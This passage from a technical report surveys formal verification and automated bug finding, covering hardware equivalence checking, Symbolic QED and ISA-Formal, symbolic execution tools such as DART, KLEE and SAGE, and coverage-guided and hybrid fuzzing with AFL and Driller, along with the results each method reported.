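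Most of a processor is harder to sign off in this way. O'Leary points out that engineers can write clear, abstract specifications for arithmetic, but that the intended behavior of other functions is spread across English text, tables and diagrams. For these other functions, Intel mostly uses SAT-based bounded model checking to find bugs. Kaivola and colleagues thought that adding formal verification to full simulation tended to look like a poor investment, but they made an exception for this kind of bug hunting, which they called very successful.

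### A proof that every design goes through

Engineers describe a chip in a programming language for hardware, at the register-transfer level (RTL). Other engineers and software tools then turn this description into gates and transistors, and rearrange them to save space, time and power. Equivalence checking proves that the new version behaves like the old one.

The query has the same form as in bug finding. The checker gives both versions the same inputs and uses a solver to search for values that make their outputs differ. Suppose the original circuit computes "not (a and b)" and the optimized one computes "(not a) or (not b)". No values of a and b make the outputs differ, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the circuits are equivalent. If someone had dropped one of the "not"s, the solver would return values of a and b that expose the error.

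This is much easier than most proofs about chips. Nobody has to write a specification, because the earlier version serves as one. The two versions also usually have matching latches, so the checker can compare the logic between latches piece by piece instead of searching through long runs.

Seger reports that 100 percent of a design goes through this check before tape-out, and that the tools are simple enough for every design engineer to use. O'Leary describes equivalence checking as widely deployed across the industry. It is the clearest exception to the view that proofs are a rare benefit of verification engines. But it covers only the translation from RTL to gates, so if the RTL has a multiplication bug, gates that match it will have the same bug and pass the check.

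### Bug hunting at Infineon and Arm

Checking that a processor handles every sequence of instructions correctly is much harder, because modern processors work on several instructions at once. *Symbolic QED Pre-silicon Verification for Automotive Microcontroller Cores* (Singh, Devarajegowda and colleagues, 2019) describes how this complicated formal verification at the chip maker Infineon. Its engineers had a property for each instruction, such as that ADD stores the correct sum. But the solver could put any instruction just before the ADD. If that instruction was a branch, the processor might rightly discard the ADD, and the property would fail. The engineers had to add constraints by hand to rule out such spurious counterexamples, and too many constraints could hide real bugs.

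Symbolic QED (Quick Error Detection) needs no specification of this kind for its main check. In the basic version, the processor runs each sequence of instructions twice, using half of its registers for the original and the other half for the copy. If both halves start with the same values, they should end with the same values, so a bounded model checker looks for a sequence after which they differ. This check would miss a bug that affects both copies in the same way, so the researchers also checked each instruction on its own against a short description of what it should do.

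They tried this on 16 versions of three processor cores for cars, which Infineon had already verified over more than five years. Symbolic QED found every logic bug on record from Infineon's own checks, as well as some that were not on record. Each took 20 seconds or less, and no counterexample was longer than 10 instructions. The difference in setup effort was large:

| | Symbolic QED | Infineon's formal checks and random simulation |
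|---|---|---|
| First core | 8 person-weeks | 17 person-months |
| Each later core | 2 person-days | 4–7 person-months |

The study has some weaknesses as a comparison. Some of the researchers had developed Symbolic QED. Infineon's designers had also fixed many early bugs without recording them, so nobody knows how Symbolic QED would have done on those. No logic bugs had turned up in the manufactured chips, so the study could not test whether the method finds bugs that all other checks miss. A manager who replaced the existing checks with Symbolic QED would save many months, but would know only that there were no failures of the kinds it looks for within the bound. *A Theoretical Framework for Symbolic Quick Error Detection* proves that, for every bug in a large class, some sequence of instructions will expose it to this method, but the solver still has to reach that sequence.

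Arm instead reduced the effort needed to write specifications. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that translates Arm's official manuals, one of which has over 2,500 pages on instructions alone, into a form that a model checker can use. ISA-Formal starts with no instructions in progress, lets the solver issue any sequence for a limited number of cycles, and checks whether the last instruction does what the manual requires. The team split the work into thousands of small properties and ran them on large clusters of computers.

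They used the method on eight processors, and in each they found bugs that would have been hard to find by simulation. In one processor, an instruction could read its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition was false. The shortest sequence that triggered this had five instructions, which had to use particular parts of the processor in a particular alignment. Another processor could merge two neighboring instructions when it should not. Engineers had tested that it merged instructions when it should, but testing that it never does so at any other time is much harder.

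ISA-Formal was far from sufficient for signing off a whole processor. For that, Reid and colleagues would have had to remove the bound and add proofs about exceptions, instruction fetching and memory management. They had decided against relying on theorem proving, in which experts guide the proofs by hand, because it is hard to hire enough experts.

Yet at Arm, too, formal verification became the primary way to check the floating-point units in Cortex-A processors, mainly through equivalence checking, according to Tech Design Forum's *Arm Cortex-A processor team focuses on formal*. The team also built tools for deep bug hunting. Nearly two-thirds of the bugs it tracked were in the memory system.

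### Adoption and first-silicon success

The best-known industry-wide figures come from a survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group. Siemens sells verification software, including formal tools. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), from Siemens' training site Verification Academy, explains that Siemens writes the questions, commissions Wilson to run the survey, and analyzes the answers.

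*An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* (Murphy, May 2024) used the survey to put formal adoption at around 30 to 35 percent of designs. About half of that use came from ready-made apps that check for common problems, such as a simple circuit getting stuck. Murphy wrote the article after a discussion with the head of Axiomise, a company that sells formal verification services. The figures leave out equivalence checking, so they understate how much the industry relies on proof. They also do not separate teams that hunt for bugs from teams that use proofs for sign-off.

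The survey also measures first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) says that only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips reported this in 2026, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) lists 320 such respondents, so 5 percent is about 16 people.

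The historical figure was around 30 percent, but Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent. Even so, Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* uses a drop from 32 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2024 to promote Siemens's formal tools.

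First-silicon success would be a poor test of formal methods even with perfect data. Chips also need new versions because of firmware, power or timing problems, and some large chip makers plan for as many as four, according to an industry executive quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail because of interactions between their parts, even though each part has passed its formal checks. The Core i7's faulty protocol was a failure of this kind. eeNews Europe's *Survey shows continued decline in first time right IC design* reports that, in an earlier edition of the survey, projects that used formal verification had fewer new versions, but those projects may also have had more money or more experienced engineers.

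Sign-off work still turns up bugs. LUBIS EDA (2026), a company that sells formal sign-off, reports verifying more than 325 hardware blocks and finding more than 900 bugs, or nearly three per block.

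## How does symbolic execution find bugs, and what has it found?

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of concrete inputs and collects the conditions that lead down each path. CBMC turns a whole C program into one formula, whereas a symbolic execution tool handles one path at a time, so it can work on programs far too large to encode at once. It can also start without a written specification, because a crash detector is enough to serve as the test oracle, which decides whether a run has failed.

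### From symbols to mixed runs

In *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (1976), James King of IBM presented the method as a middle way between testing, which checks a few inputs, and proving, which covers them all. One example adds three numbers in a roundabout way:

```
X = A + B
Y = B + C
Z = X + Y - B
```

Running the program on the inputs 1, 3 and 5 gives Z = 9. A single run on the symbols a, b and c gives Z = a + b + c, which proves that the program adds any three integers correctly.

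The outcome of a branch in a program may depend on the symbols. If both outcomes are possible, the execution splits into two copies, one for each. Each copy adds its outcome to its path condition, which is the formula an input must satisfy to make the program follow that path. A loop can make this process endless. If a program raises X to the power Y by repeated multiplication, it has a separate path for every positive value of Y. For this reason King called the method "still basically a testing methodology". King's system, EFFIGY, stopped at each split and let the user choose which path to follow.

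Real programs also contain operations that a solver cannot handle. *DART* (2005), by Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, dealt with this by running the program on concrete and symbolic values at the same time. Consider a slightly shortened version of one of their examples:

```
if (x*x*x > 0)
    if (x > 0 && y == 10) abort();
```

DART's solver could reason only about linear arithmetic, so a purely symbolic tool using it would get stuck on x*x*x in the first line. DART instead runs the program with random values, such as x = 7 and y = 52. The program computes 7*7*7 and continues, and the run ends because y is not 10. DART then keeps x = 7, solves for y = 10, and reaches the abort on its second run.

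Godefroid and colleagues proved that DART has three possible outcomes. If it reports a bug, some input really does lead to an abort. If it stops without reporting a bug, it has covered every path and no input leads to an abort. Otherwise it runs forever. The second outcome is possible only if DART never had to replace a symbolic expression with a concrete value in a way that might make it miss a path.

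DART produced the first two outcomes on a toy air-conditioning controller. With one message as input, it covered every path in 6 runs, which proved that no single message could make the controller fail. With two messages, DART found a failure on its seventh run. The first message closed the door while the room was cool, and the second reported that the room had become hot. The controller turned on the cooling only when the door closed, so the room stayed hot. A random pair of 32-bit messages has a 1 in 2^64 chance of being this pair.

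On a larger target, an internet telephony library called oSIP, DART crashed about 65 percent of some 600 functions. That figure may overstate how many would crash in real use, because DART called each function directly with arguments it generated, including null pointers, and programs that use the library might never make some of those calls.

Two other tools, CUTE and EXE, extended the idea. Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005), in *CUTE*, handled inputs that contain pointers, such as linked lists, and coined the word "concolic" for mixed concrete and symbolic execution. They credit Larson and Austin with first combining the two. CUTE found a crash and an infinite loop in SGLIB, a C library used in a commercial tool, and SGLIB's developers fixed both. A Stanford group introduced EXE in 2006 (Cadar, Ganesh and colleagues, *EXE*). It let the input be anything at first, ran ordinary statements as usual,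 and split the execution whenever a branch depended on the input, instead of rerunning the program from the start for each path.

### How a solver answers a path query

A path condition involves bytes, machine integers and memory, but a SAT solver accepts only clauses over true-or-false variables, so the condition has to be translated. Suppose a program compares an input byte with the letter b, which is 01100010 in binary. "The byte is b" becomes eight clauses with one entry each, each fixing one digit. "The byte is not b" becomes one clause with eight entries, which requires at least one digit to differ.

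Addition takes more clauses. Each digit of a sum depends on the two digits above it and the carry from the previous column. Eight clauses define the digit, and six define the next carry. One of those six, "not a or not b or carry", forces a carry if both digits are 1. A 32-bit addition therefore needs fewer than 450 clauses. Multiplying two unknown 32-bit numbers takes thousands, and the resulting formulas are often hard to solve.

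To reason about memory, a solver needs rules about arrays. If a program writes a value at position j and then reads position i, it gets the new value if i = j and the old contents otherwise. Two reads from an unchanged array must also agree whenever their positions are equal. A path with 1,000 reads has 499,500 pairs that might need this second rule. STP, the solver built for EXE, leaves out most of these constraints at first. It gives the remaining constraints to a SAT solver, checks the proposed solution against the array rules, and adds constraints if the solution breaks any of the rules.

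Z3 splits the work between a SAT core and theory solvers, as in the earlier example with "a is at least 3". Its array solver adds constraints about reads and writes when they become relevant. Z3 also handles machine integers mainly by translating them into single bits.

The tool that sends the queries can greatly reduce the solver's work. *KLEE* (2008), by Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, describes a successor to EXE that gives each object in memory its own array. With all of memory in a single array, STP could almost never solve the queries. KLEE also removes irrelevant conditions from queries and reuses earlier answers when they settle a new one. For example, whether i can be 20 when i < j, j < 20 and k > 0 does not depend on k, so KLEE drops the condition on k. On a sample of programs, these two measures cut the average number of solver queries from 13,717 to 699 and the running time from 300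 seconds to 20.

### From "good" to "bad!"

SAGE, the Microsoft tool behind the earlier `abort` example, applies mixed execution to programs that read files. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) explains its search with a function that reads four bytes. The function compares them in turn with "b", "a", "d" and "!", using a separate branch for each, and aborts if at least three match. Of the 4.3 billion possible inputs, 1,021 make it abort, or about one in 4.2 million.

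SAGE starts from a valid input, called a seed. Here the seed is "good", which matches nothing, so its path condition has four parts:

i₀ ≠ b **and** i₁ ≠ a **and** i₂ ≠ d **and** i₃ ≠ !

SAGE negates each part in turn, keeping the parts before it and dropping the parts after it. To negate the third part, it queries the solver for an input where i₀ ≠ b, i₁ ≠ a and i₂ = d. Only the third byte needs to change, which gives "godd". The four queries produce four new inputs, which form the first generation.

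SAGE can start again from each of these inputs. To avoid repeating work, it negates only conditions that come after the one it negated to create the input. For example, it created "gaod" by negating the second condition, so it changes only the third and fourth bytes of that input. It derives no new inputs from "goo!", which came from negating the last condition.

| Generation | Inputs |
|---|---|
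| 0 | good |
| 1 | bood, gaod, godd, goo! |
| 2 | baod, bodd, boo!, gadd, gao!, god! |
| 3 | badd, bao!, bod!, gad! |
| 4 | bad! |

The 16 inputs cover all 16 paths through the function. In this example, the generation number equals the number of matching bytes, so the first failures appear in generation 3 and "bad!" appears in generation 4.

This is called generational search. A depth-first search would cover the same 16 paths, but it negates only the last available condition after each run, so each run yields at most one new input. The difference is small for a function with four branches but large for a program that executes hundreds of millions of instructions while reading a file, because replaying such a run symbolically is slow.

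Godefroid and colleagues compared generational search with depth-first search on a media player's file parser. A symbolic execution took about 25 minutes on average, while an ordinary test took seconds. In ten hours, generational search produced 1,253 tests from only six symbolic executions, and 15 of the tests crashed the parser. Depth-first search from the same seed spent nearly all its time on symbolic execution and produced 18 tests, none of which caused a crash. Generational search also reached 9,564 new blocks of code, compared with 244 for depth-first search.

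Generational search also handles wrong predictions better than depth-first search. SAGE simplified multiplication, division and some other operations by inserting values from the concrete run, so a new input often took a different path from the one SAGE had predicted. The developers call this a divergence, and in the runs they measured, the divergence rate was often above 60 percent. Divergences caused one depth-first search to get stuck and end after 18 minutes. SAGE scores every new input by how much new code it reaches, so a divergent input that repeats an old path goes to the bottom of the list and the search continues with other inputs.

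### What SAGE found

In April 2007, Microsoft released an emergency patch for the Windows code that reads animated cursors. An earlier patch had made this code check the length of a file's first "anih" header record, but not of any later ones. A file with a second header could therefore corrupt memory. Microsoft had tested the code extensively with black-box fuzzing, which randomly changes valid inputs and runs the program on the results. But every starting file had only one header, and the random changes never produced a suitable second one.

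Godefroid and colleagues gave SAGE an ordinary cursor file with one header, but no information about the file format. The first run produced a path condition with 341 parts. After 7,706 tests, which took 7 hours 36 minutes on one processor core, SAGE had changed another record's label from "LIST" to "anih", and the program crashed. This is quite close to the toy example, since code that checks for a four-letter label produces a constraint that the solver can satisfy by putting those letters in the file.

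This test used a known bug, which the security researcher Alex Sotirov had reported to Microsoft in December 2006. SAGE's developers pointed their tool directly at the faulty parser, which later became the subject of a memory-safety proof. The same paper also reports that SAGE found more than 30 new bugs in large Windows applications that Microsoft had already shipped, including two serious ones in a compressed-file parser that testers had fuzzed extensively.

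Microsoft then ran SAGE on a much larger scale. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar report in *Billions and Billions of Constraints* that it ran for more than 400 machine-years between 2007 and 2012, on hundreds of applications. They recorded over 3.4 billion solved constraints from June 2010 alone. During the development of Windows 7, SAGE found about one-third of the bugs that file fuzzing exposed. It usually ran last, so static analysis and black-box fuzzing had already missed these bugs.

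That is strong evidence that the solver was useful, though the comparison was not controlled. Microsoft did not publish the number of bugs, and nobody tested what else the black-box fuzzers would find with the same extra machine time. The share also covers only the Windows 7 bugs that file fuzzing can expose.

Most of the solver's work did not produce a test. Bounimova and colleagues give figures for one symbolic execution of a large Office application reading a 47-kilobyte file:

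| | Number |
|---|---|
| Instructions executed | 1,455,506,956 |
| Queries sent to the solver | 25,958 |
| Satisfiable queries, each giving a new test | 2,980 |
| Unsatisfiable queries | 22,978 |
| Queries that timed out after 5 seconds | 0 |

Only about 11 percent of the queries gave SAGE a new input to run. Each of the others was, in effect, a proof that no input could follow the recorded path up to a certain branch and then take the other direction, and SAGE did not use these proofs any further. Bounimova and colleagues found that most symbolic executions had more unsatisfiable queries than satisfiable ones, especially for branches late in a path, where many earlier conditions restrict the input.

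In this run, the solver spent only 953 seconds on all 25,958 wasted queries, while the symbolic execution itself took 2,745 seconds. A bug hunter can accept many unsatisfiable queries if one satisfiable query leads to a security bug that other tools have missed.

### What KLEE found

SAGE varies the path of a recorded run and then uses a crash detector to check each new input. KLEE splits the execution at branches, as EXE did, and also queries the solver at every dangerous operation, such as a division or a memory access. If an input that follows the current path could cause an error there, KLEE produces it. It can therefore catch a division by zero even if an ordinary test would have divided by 5.

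Cadar and colleagues tested KLEE on all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic Unix tools such as `ls` and `sort`. Testing all of them kept the researchers from picking only the programs where KLEE did well. In about an hour per program, KLEE generated tests that covered an average of 90.9 percent of each program's lines, compared with 68.4 percent for the test suite that the developers had built over fifteen years.

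Line coverage makes KLEE's tests look slightly better than they were in this comparison. The developers' tests typically checked whether a program printed the right answer, but KLEE's checked only for crashes and similar errors, so they could run a line that computed the wrong result without detecting the mistake. In the SAGE experiments, several searches also kept reaching new code without finding new bugs.

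KLEE did, however, find ten bugs in Coreutils, three of which dated from 1992 or earlier. One was in `pr`, which divides text into pages. To expand a tab, `pr` calculates how far the current position is from the next tab stop. Its programmers had assumed that the remainder in this calculation could not be negative, but backspaces can make the position, and therefore the remainder, negative. The program could then write almost twice as many characters as its buffer could hold. The developers confirmed and fixed the Coreutils bugs within two days, except for one that they had already fixed in an unreleased version. In all, KLEE found 56 serious bugs across 452 programs, including other Unix tools and an operating system kernel.

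Cadar and colleagues also looked for wrong answers without writing a specification. They gave the same symbolic input to a Coreutils program and its counterpart in BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools for small devices, and used KLEE to search for inputs that produced different outputs. This exposed a bug in BusyBox's `comm`, which compares two files. Given one file containing "a" and another containing "b", it behaved as if they were the same. Many of the other mismatches were due to missing features.

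Some of the Coreutils results later proved hard to repeat. In August 2010 a user reported on KLEE's mailing list that the tool no longer reproduced the published bugs. Cristian Cadar replied that the current version missed the bugs in `mkdir` and `mkfifo`, although a version from the previous October had apparently found them. Daniel Dunbar, another of KLEE's creators, explained that the version used in the paper predated the public release and that the team had no good tests for whether KLEE still found its old bugs. The project's page *OSDI'08 Coreutils Experiments* says that major changes to KLEE, its solver and its compiler tools have considerably altered its behavior on these programs.

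Anyone can confirm the bugs by running the old programs on the published inputs. But KLEE's search proved fragile, since a small change in the order in which it explores paths can decide whether it reaches a bug within an hour.

KLEE did less well in a later test on other programs. *Evaluating Manual Intervention to Address the Challenges of Bug Finding with KLEE* (2018) ran KLEE on a collection of real programs with known bugs, and KLEE found no bugs in most of the program versions. The main exception was tcpdump, which displays network traffic, where KLEE also found several unreported bugs. Coreutils may have suited KLEE unusually well, because most of its programs do something interesting with a few short arguments and a small file.

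### Why the search almost never becomes a proof

In principle, a tool that covers every path and settles every query has verified the program. DART did this for the controller when it received one message. KLEE did it for a function that computes remainders with a shortcut for powers of two. The researchers added an assertion that the function's result equals that of the ordinary remainder operation, and KLEE proved the assertion for every non-zero divisor by covering two paths.

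Larger programs have too many paths. Twenty independent branches in a row give over a million paths, and thirty give over a billion. This is path explosion, and it sets in early. `hostid` does little more than print a number that identifies the computer, yet KLEE had 95,982 unfinished paths in memory at one point while running it. DART shows the growth even more clearly. Godefroid and colleagues used it to look for a known attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which lets two parties confirm each other's identity:

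| Messages | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | no attack |
| 2 | 85 | no attack |
| 3 | 6,260 | no attack |
| 4 | 328,459 | attack found |

The last search took 18 minutes. DART would have needed even more runs to prove that no four-message attack existed, and adding a fifth message would have made the search far longer still.

Much of this work is repetitive. In one session on about 200 Windows applications, SAGE negated conditions 290,430 times, but those conditions came from only 3,360 distinct branches, many of them in code that the applications shared. Godefroid's *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* proposes testing functions separately and storing a summary of each one's behavior, so that the tool need not explore a function again at every call, which can reduce the work exponentially. Even so, SAGE's developers expected that a search of, say, one night would still not cover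 every path in their largest target programs.

A program also depends on its environment, which includes the operating system, the network and the user. To explore what happens when a file has different contents or a disk is full, the tool needs a model of that environment. KLEE's developers wrote about 2,500 lines of C to model some 40 system calls. Their model file system had one directory and a fixed number of small files. When they also let system calls fail, as they can on a real computer, KLEE's coverage of `pwd` rose from 21 percent to 73 percent. SAGE instead records what the operating system did in a real run and varies only the contents of the input file. This avoids the work of writing models, but SAGE cannot show what would happen if the operating system responded differently.

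Finally, the solver may not finish. When a query times out, the tool cannot determine whether any input can take the other side of the branch. It can skip the branch and keep looking for bugs, but its results no longer guarantee that every path was covered. KLEE's developers had to shrink a large buffer in `sort` because it caused problems for the solver.

SAGE avoided hard queries by inserting concrete values and by limiting how often it would negate the same branch, so the zero timeouts in the Office run don't show that such queries are rarely a problem. In that run it dropped 193,953 constraints because they exceeded a limit. Bounimova and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can make SAGE miss bugs, but they accepted this because without the limits SAGE would spend its time on ever longer path conditions and test fewer inputs.

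Even a search that finishes usually covers only inputs up to a certain size, as in the bounded checks of the sorting routine. In the Coreutils runs, KLEE gave most programs at most three short arguments and eight bytes in each input file. For eight programs with poor coverage, the researchers read the manual and allowed larger inputs.

### Current uses

Symbolic execution works best on small programs with a simple environment, such as smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Halmos, an open-source tool for Ethereum contracts, runs developers' existing tests with symbols in place of the test values. A developer who has tested that a transfer of 100 coins leaves the total unchanged can then check every amount at once. Halmos limits the number of times it follows a loop, so a passing result covers only executions within that limit.

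Firmware, the software built into devices, is harder to analyze. Analysts often have only the compiled code, which tools such as angr can execute symbolically, much as SAGE did with compiled Windows programs. But firmware constantly reads from sensors, timers and radios, and analysts rarely have good models of these. They can treat each reading as a new symbol, but this may produce spurious counterexamples that depend on values the hardware would never produce.

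Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose which path to explore next. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) uses a language model to guide KLEE toward code that may contain vulnerabilities. In ten-hour runs of 14 search strategies, the guided version covered 126 percent more lines and 42 percent more basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) than the most recent rival strategy. The researchers measured coverage during KLEE's own execution, whereas Cadar and colleagues measured it by replaying KLEE's tests on the original programs, so the results are not directly comparable with the Coreutils figures.

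## Why did fuzzing overtake symbolic execution?

SAGE found security bugs at Microsoft that fuzzing had missed, but symbolic execution had little impact outside the company. Michal Zalewski, then a security researcher at Google, estimated in *Symbolic execution in vuln research* (2015) that fairly "dumb" fuzzers had found about 70 percent of recently disclosed remote code execution vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Zalewski credited almost all the rest to people who read code or experimented by hand.

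The 70 percent figure was an informed guess by the creator of a popular fuzzer. Public records undercount tools like SAGE, because a company that fixes a bug before release has little reason to announce it. Still, SecurityWeek reported that initial results from a survey Zalewski ran also showed that a large part of public vulnerability research involved fuzzing tools.

Zalewski blamed the researchers more than symbolic execution itself. The code for SAGE and for Mayhem, another symbolic execution tool, was not public, so outsiders could not check the results or build on them. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, several teams claimed that their tools would have found it. Zalewski replied that it is easy to fool oneself when looking for a known bug, and asked why these tools were not regularly finding similar bugs.

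### How AFL decides which inputs to keep

The black-box fuzzers that Microsoft used alongside SAGE made no use of runs that did not crash. Zalewski's fuzzer, American fuzzy lop (AFL), popularized coverage-guided fuzzing, which runs a program on many mutated inputs and keeps those that reach new code.

Zalewski's *american fuzzy lop* describes a simple loop. AFL takes a file from a queue, trims it as far as it can without changing the program's behavior, and mutates it repeatedly. It flips bits, adds small numbers, inserts values such as 0 or the largest integer, and splices files together. If a mutated file makes the program do something new, AFL adds that file to the queue for further mutation.

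AFL detects new behavior by adding a few instructions to the program during compilation. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a copy of Zalewski's own description, explains that each block of code gets a random number. When the program jumps from one block to another, the added instructions combine the two numbers into a position in a 64-kilobyte table and add 1 to the counter there. The table therefore records which jumps, called edges, occurred and roughly how often. Some edges share a position, about 7 percent of them in a program with 10,000 branches. AFL uses a small table despite these collisions because it can scan one in microseconds.

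Suppose a program compares the first four bytes of a file with "bad!" and stops at the first mismatch. A random four-byte file has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching. If AFL starts from "good" and each mutation sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value, about 1 in 1,024 mutations will produce "bood". AFL keeps that file because it reaches the second comparison, then needs about 1,024 more mutations to find the "a". If AFL always works on its newest file, it needs roughly 4,100 mutations to reach "bad!". This takes about a second at 4,000 runs per second, a speed *afl internals coverage guided fuzzing* gives for AFL's successor AFL++. Blind guessing at the same speed would take about 12 days on average.

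Zalewski measured the benefit on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes to a file. Each session began with a meaningless text file:

| Guidance | Code blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| None (similar number of runs) | 228 | 265 |
| Keep files that reach new blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| Keep files that reach new edges | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| AFL (new edges and new counts) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

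The unguided fuzzer produced only the first four bytes of a valid list of changes, while AFL produced a list with four separate parts. This was one program, chosen by AFL's developer, but the gap is large.

AFL avoids path explosion by ignoring most paths. SAGE's toy function checks all four letters whether or not the earlier ones match. Once AFL has kept "bood" and "gaod", it discards "baod", because the first two inputs have already covered every edge on its path. SAGE would treat it as a new path. AFL can still reach the function's abort by changing several letters at once or by splicing files, but it may need many more attempts.

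### How much can a smarter test cost?

A symbolic execution tool needs only a few queries to find the input "bad!", but each query takes time that a fuzzer could use to run more tests. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much extra time per test is worthwhile.

They divide a program's possible inputs into k groups. Either every input in a group triggers the same error or none does, so one test per group is enough. Random testing takes 1 unit of time per test, but it often picks an input from a group it has already tested. The systematic method never repeats a group, but it must analyze the program, so each test takes c units. A tester has confidence x when the tested groups contain a share x of all inputs. If no test has failed by the time confidence reaches 90 percent, the program works on at least 90 percent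 of its inputs.

With 100 groups of equal size and c = 2, the systematic method has tested 40 groups after 80 units of time. Random testing has run 80 tests by then, which cover 55 groups on average. The two methods are even at about 160 units, when each has covered about 80 groups, and the systematic method leads from then on.

For groups of any size, a short argument gives the highest cost at which the systematic method can still win:

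1. After n random tests, a group that holds a share p of the inputs is still untested with probability at most e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. On average, the group adds at most p × e^(−np) to the untested share of inputs. A large group adds little because a test has probably hit it, and a tiny group adds little because it holds few inputs. The worst size is p = 1/n, which adds 1/(en).
2. All k groups together therefore leave at most k/(en) of the inputs untested. This falls to 1 − x when n = k/(e(1 − x)), so random testing needs no more time than that.
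3. The systematic method tests groups in random order, so it must test a share x of them on average. This takes ckx units of time.

Setting the two times equal gives:

c = 1 / (e × x × (1 − x))

The number of groups cancels out, so the limit depends only on the confidence required. For 90 percent confidence it is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test may take at most 41 milliseconds. If it takes longer, random testing is expected to reach 90 percent first on any program that fits the model.

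The true limit is often lower. With many groups of equal size, the systematic method must take less than about 26 milliseconds. For 99 percent confidence, the formula gives a limit of c = 37, but in Böhme and Paul's simulations with four distributions of group sizes, the systematic method always lost when c was above 7.

### Rare bugs change the answer

Confidence is measured as a share of inputs, so it is a poor measure for rare bugs. The function `f` from the start of this report aborts on one of its 4.3 billion inputs. A single random test almost certainly misses the bug, yet it gives more than 99.9999999 percent confidence in `f`. An attacker can choose the one input that fails, so the bug's rarity gives little protection.

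Böhme and Paul therefore also ask which method finds more errors in a fixed time. In one example, a program has a million paths, and a random input has a 1 in 100 million chance of following the rarest one. At 10 milliseconds per test, random testing makes 360,000 attempts in an hour, which gives it about a 0.36 percent chance of reaching that path. A symbolic execution tool that takes one second per test covers 3,600 of the million paths in the same hour, which is also 0.36 percent. The tool can therefore be 100 times slower per test and still do as well on the rarest paths.

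The simulations show the same effect. When a few of the 1,000 groups held nearly all the inputs and most were extremely small, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still match random testing.

Several of the model's assumptions favor the systematic method. No real tool can determine which inputs share an error, so it repeats some groups and misses others. The model also keeps c constant, while in practice analysis tends to take longer on larger programs and on the last hard-to-reach parts of the code. Böhme and Paul's earlier *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014) notes that if c grows with program size, random testing always wins above some size.

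The model's systematic method picks groups in random order, which puts it at a disadvantage because a good tool might choose the most suspicious code first. The model also assumes that errors are deterministic, so it covers a bug that depends on timing only if the test also sets the timing.

AFL fits neither side of the comparison. It does almost no analysis, so each test takes about as little time as a random one, but it does not choose inputs uniformly. It builds on files that have already passed some checks, so it can reach code that uniform random inputs would practically never reach. The model explains why quick tests are hard to beat, but not how well AFL does.

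It also suggests combining the two methods. Random testing finds new groups quickly at first and then slows down, so a tester should switch to the other method when the expected wait for the next new group exceeds c. With groups of equal size and c = 5, this happens once random testing has covered 80 percent of them. In most of the simulations, the combination did better than either method alone. When group sizes were extremely uneven, it sometimes did slightly worse than the better one.

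### Driller calls the solver when AFL is stuck

AFL makes steady progress on "bad!" because the program checks one letter at a time. If a program compares a whole 32-bit number with 0x0123ABCD, a nearly correct guess reaches no new edge, so each guess again has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. A solver can find the number with one easy query. A hybrid fuzzer mutates inputs as AFL does and calls symbolic execution when mutation stops reaching new code.

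*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) combined AFL with the symbolic execution tool angr. It runs AFL until a certain number of mutations in a row have reached nothing new. Then angr replays each input that AFL kept, with every byte fixed so that there is only one path to follow. At each branch, angr checks whether the other direction would be new to AFL. If so, it releases the fixed bytes and has the solver look for an input that satisfies the conditions of the path so far but takes the other direction. AFL then continues from any input the solver finds.

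One example program in the Driller paper reads 100 characters, checks that exactly 25 of them are "B", and then checks for a particular 32-bit number. Symbolic execution alone faces up to 2^100 paths, because each character can be a "B" or not. AFL can get the count right by trial and error, but it cannot guess the number. Driller uses AFL to get the count right and the solver to find the number.

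Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automatic hacking systems. Each method had up to 24 hours per program:

| Method | Programs crashed |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| At least one of these two | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

AFL alone was responsible for most of Driller's success. Of the 58 programs that AFL could not crash, it got stuck on 41. The solver produced useful new inputs for only 13 of those 41, and these led to nine more crashes. Driller and AFL both used four processor cores per program for fuzzing, but Driller could also draw on 64 shared cores for symbolic execution. Nobody tested what AFL would have found with those extra cores.

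On those 13 programs, however, the solver made a large difference. AFL's first attempt reached only 28 percent of the edges that Driller eventually found. The solver's inputs reached another 15 percent directly, and AFL found the remaining 57 percent by mutating those inputs.

One of the 13 was a program that tests electrical designs. AFL got stuck after 58 blocks of code because the first command had to be the number 13980 or 809110. The solver supplied both numbers and later solved another check, after which AFL reached 271 more blocks by itself. A third call to the solver found the codes for particular circuit components, and the program crashed after about two and a quarter hours. The bug was a missing check on ordinary input, which AFL could find easily once it reached that code.

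### QSYM and SymCC make symbolic execution faster

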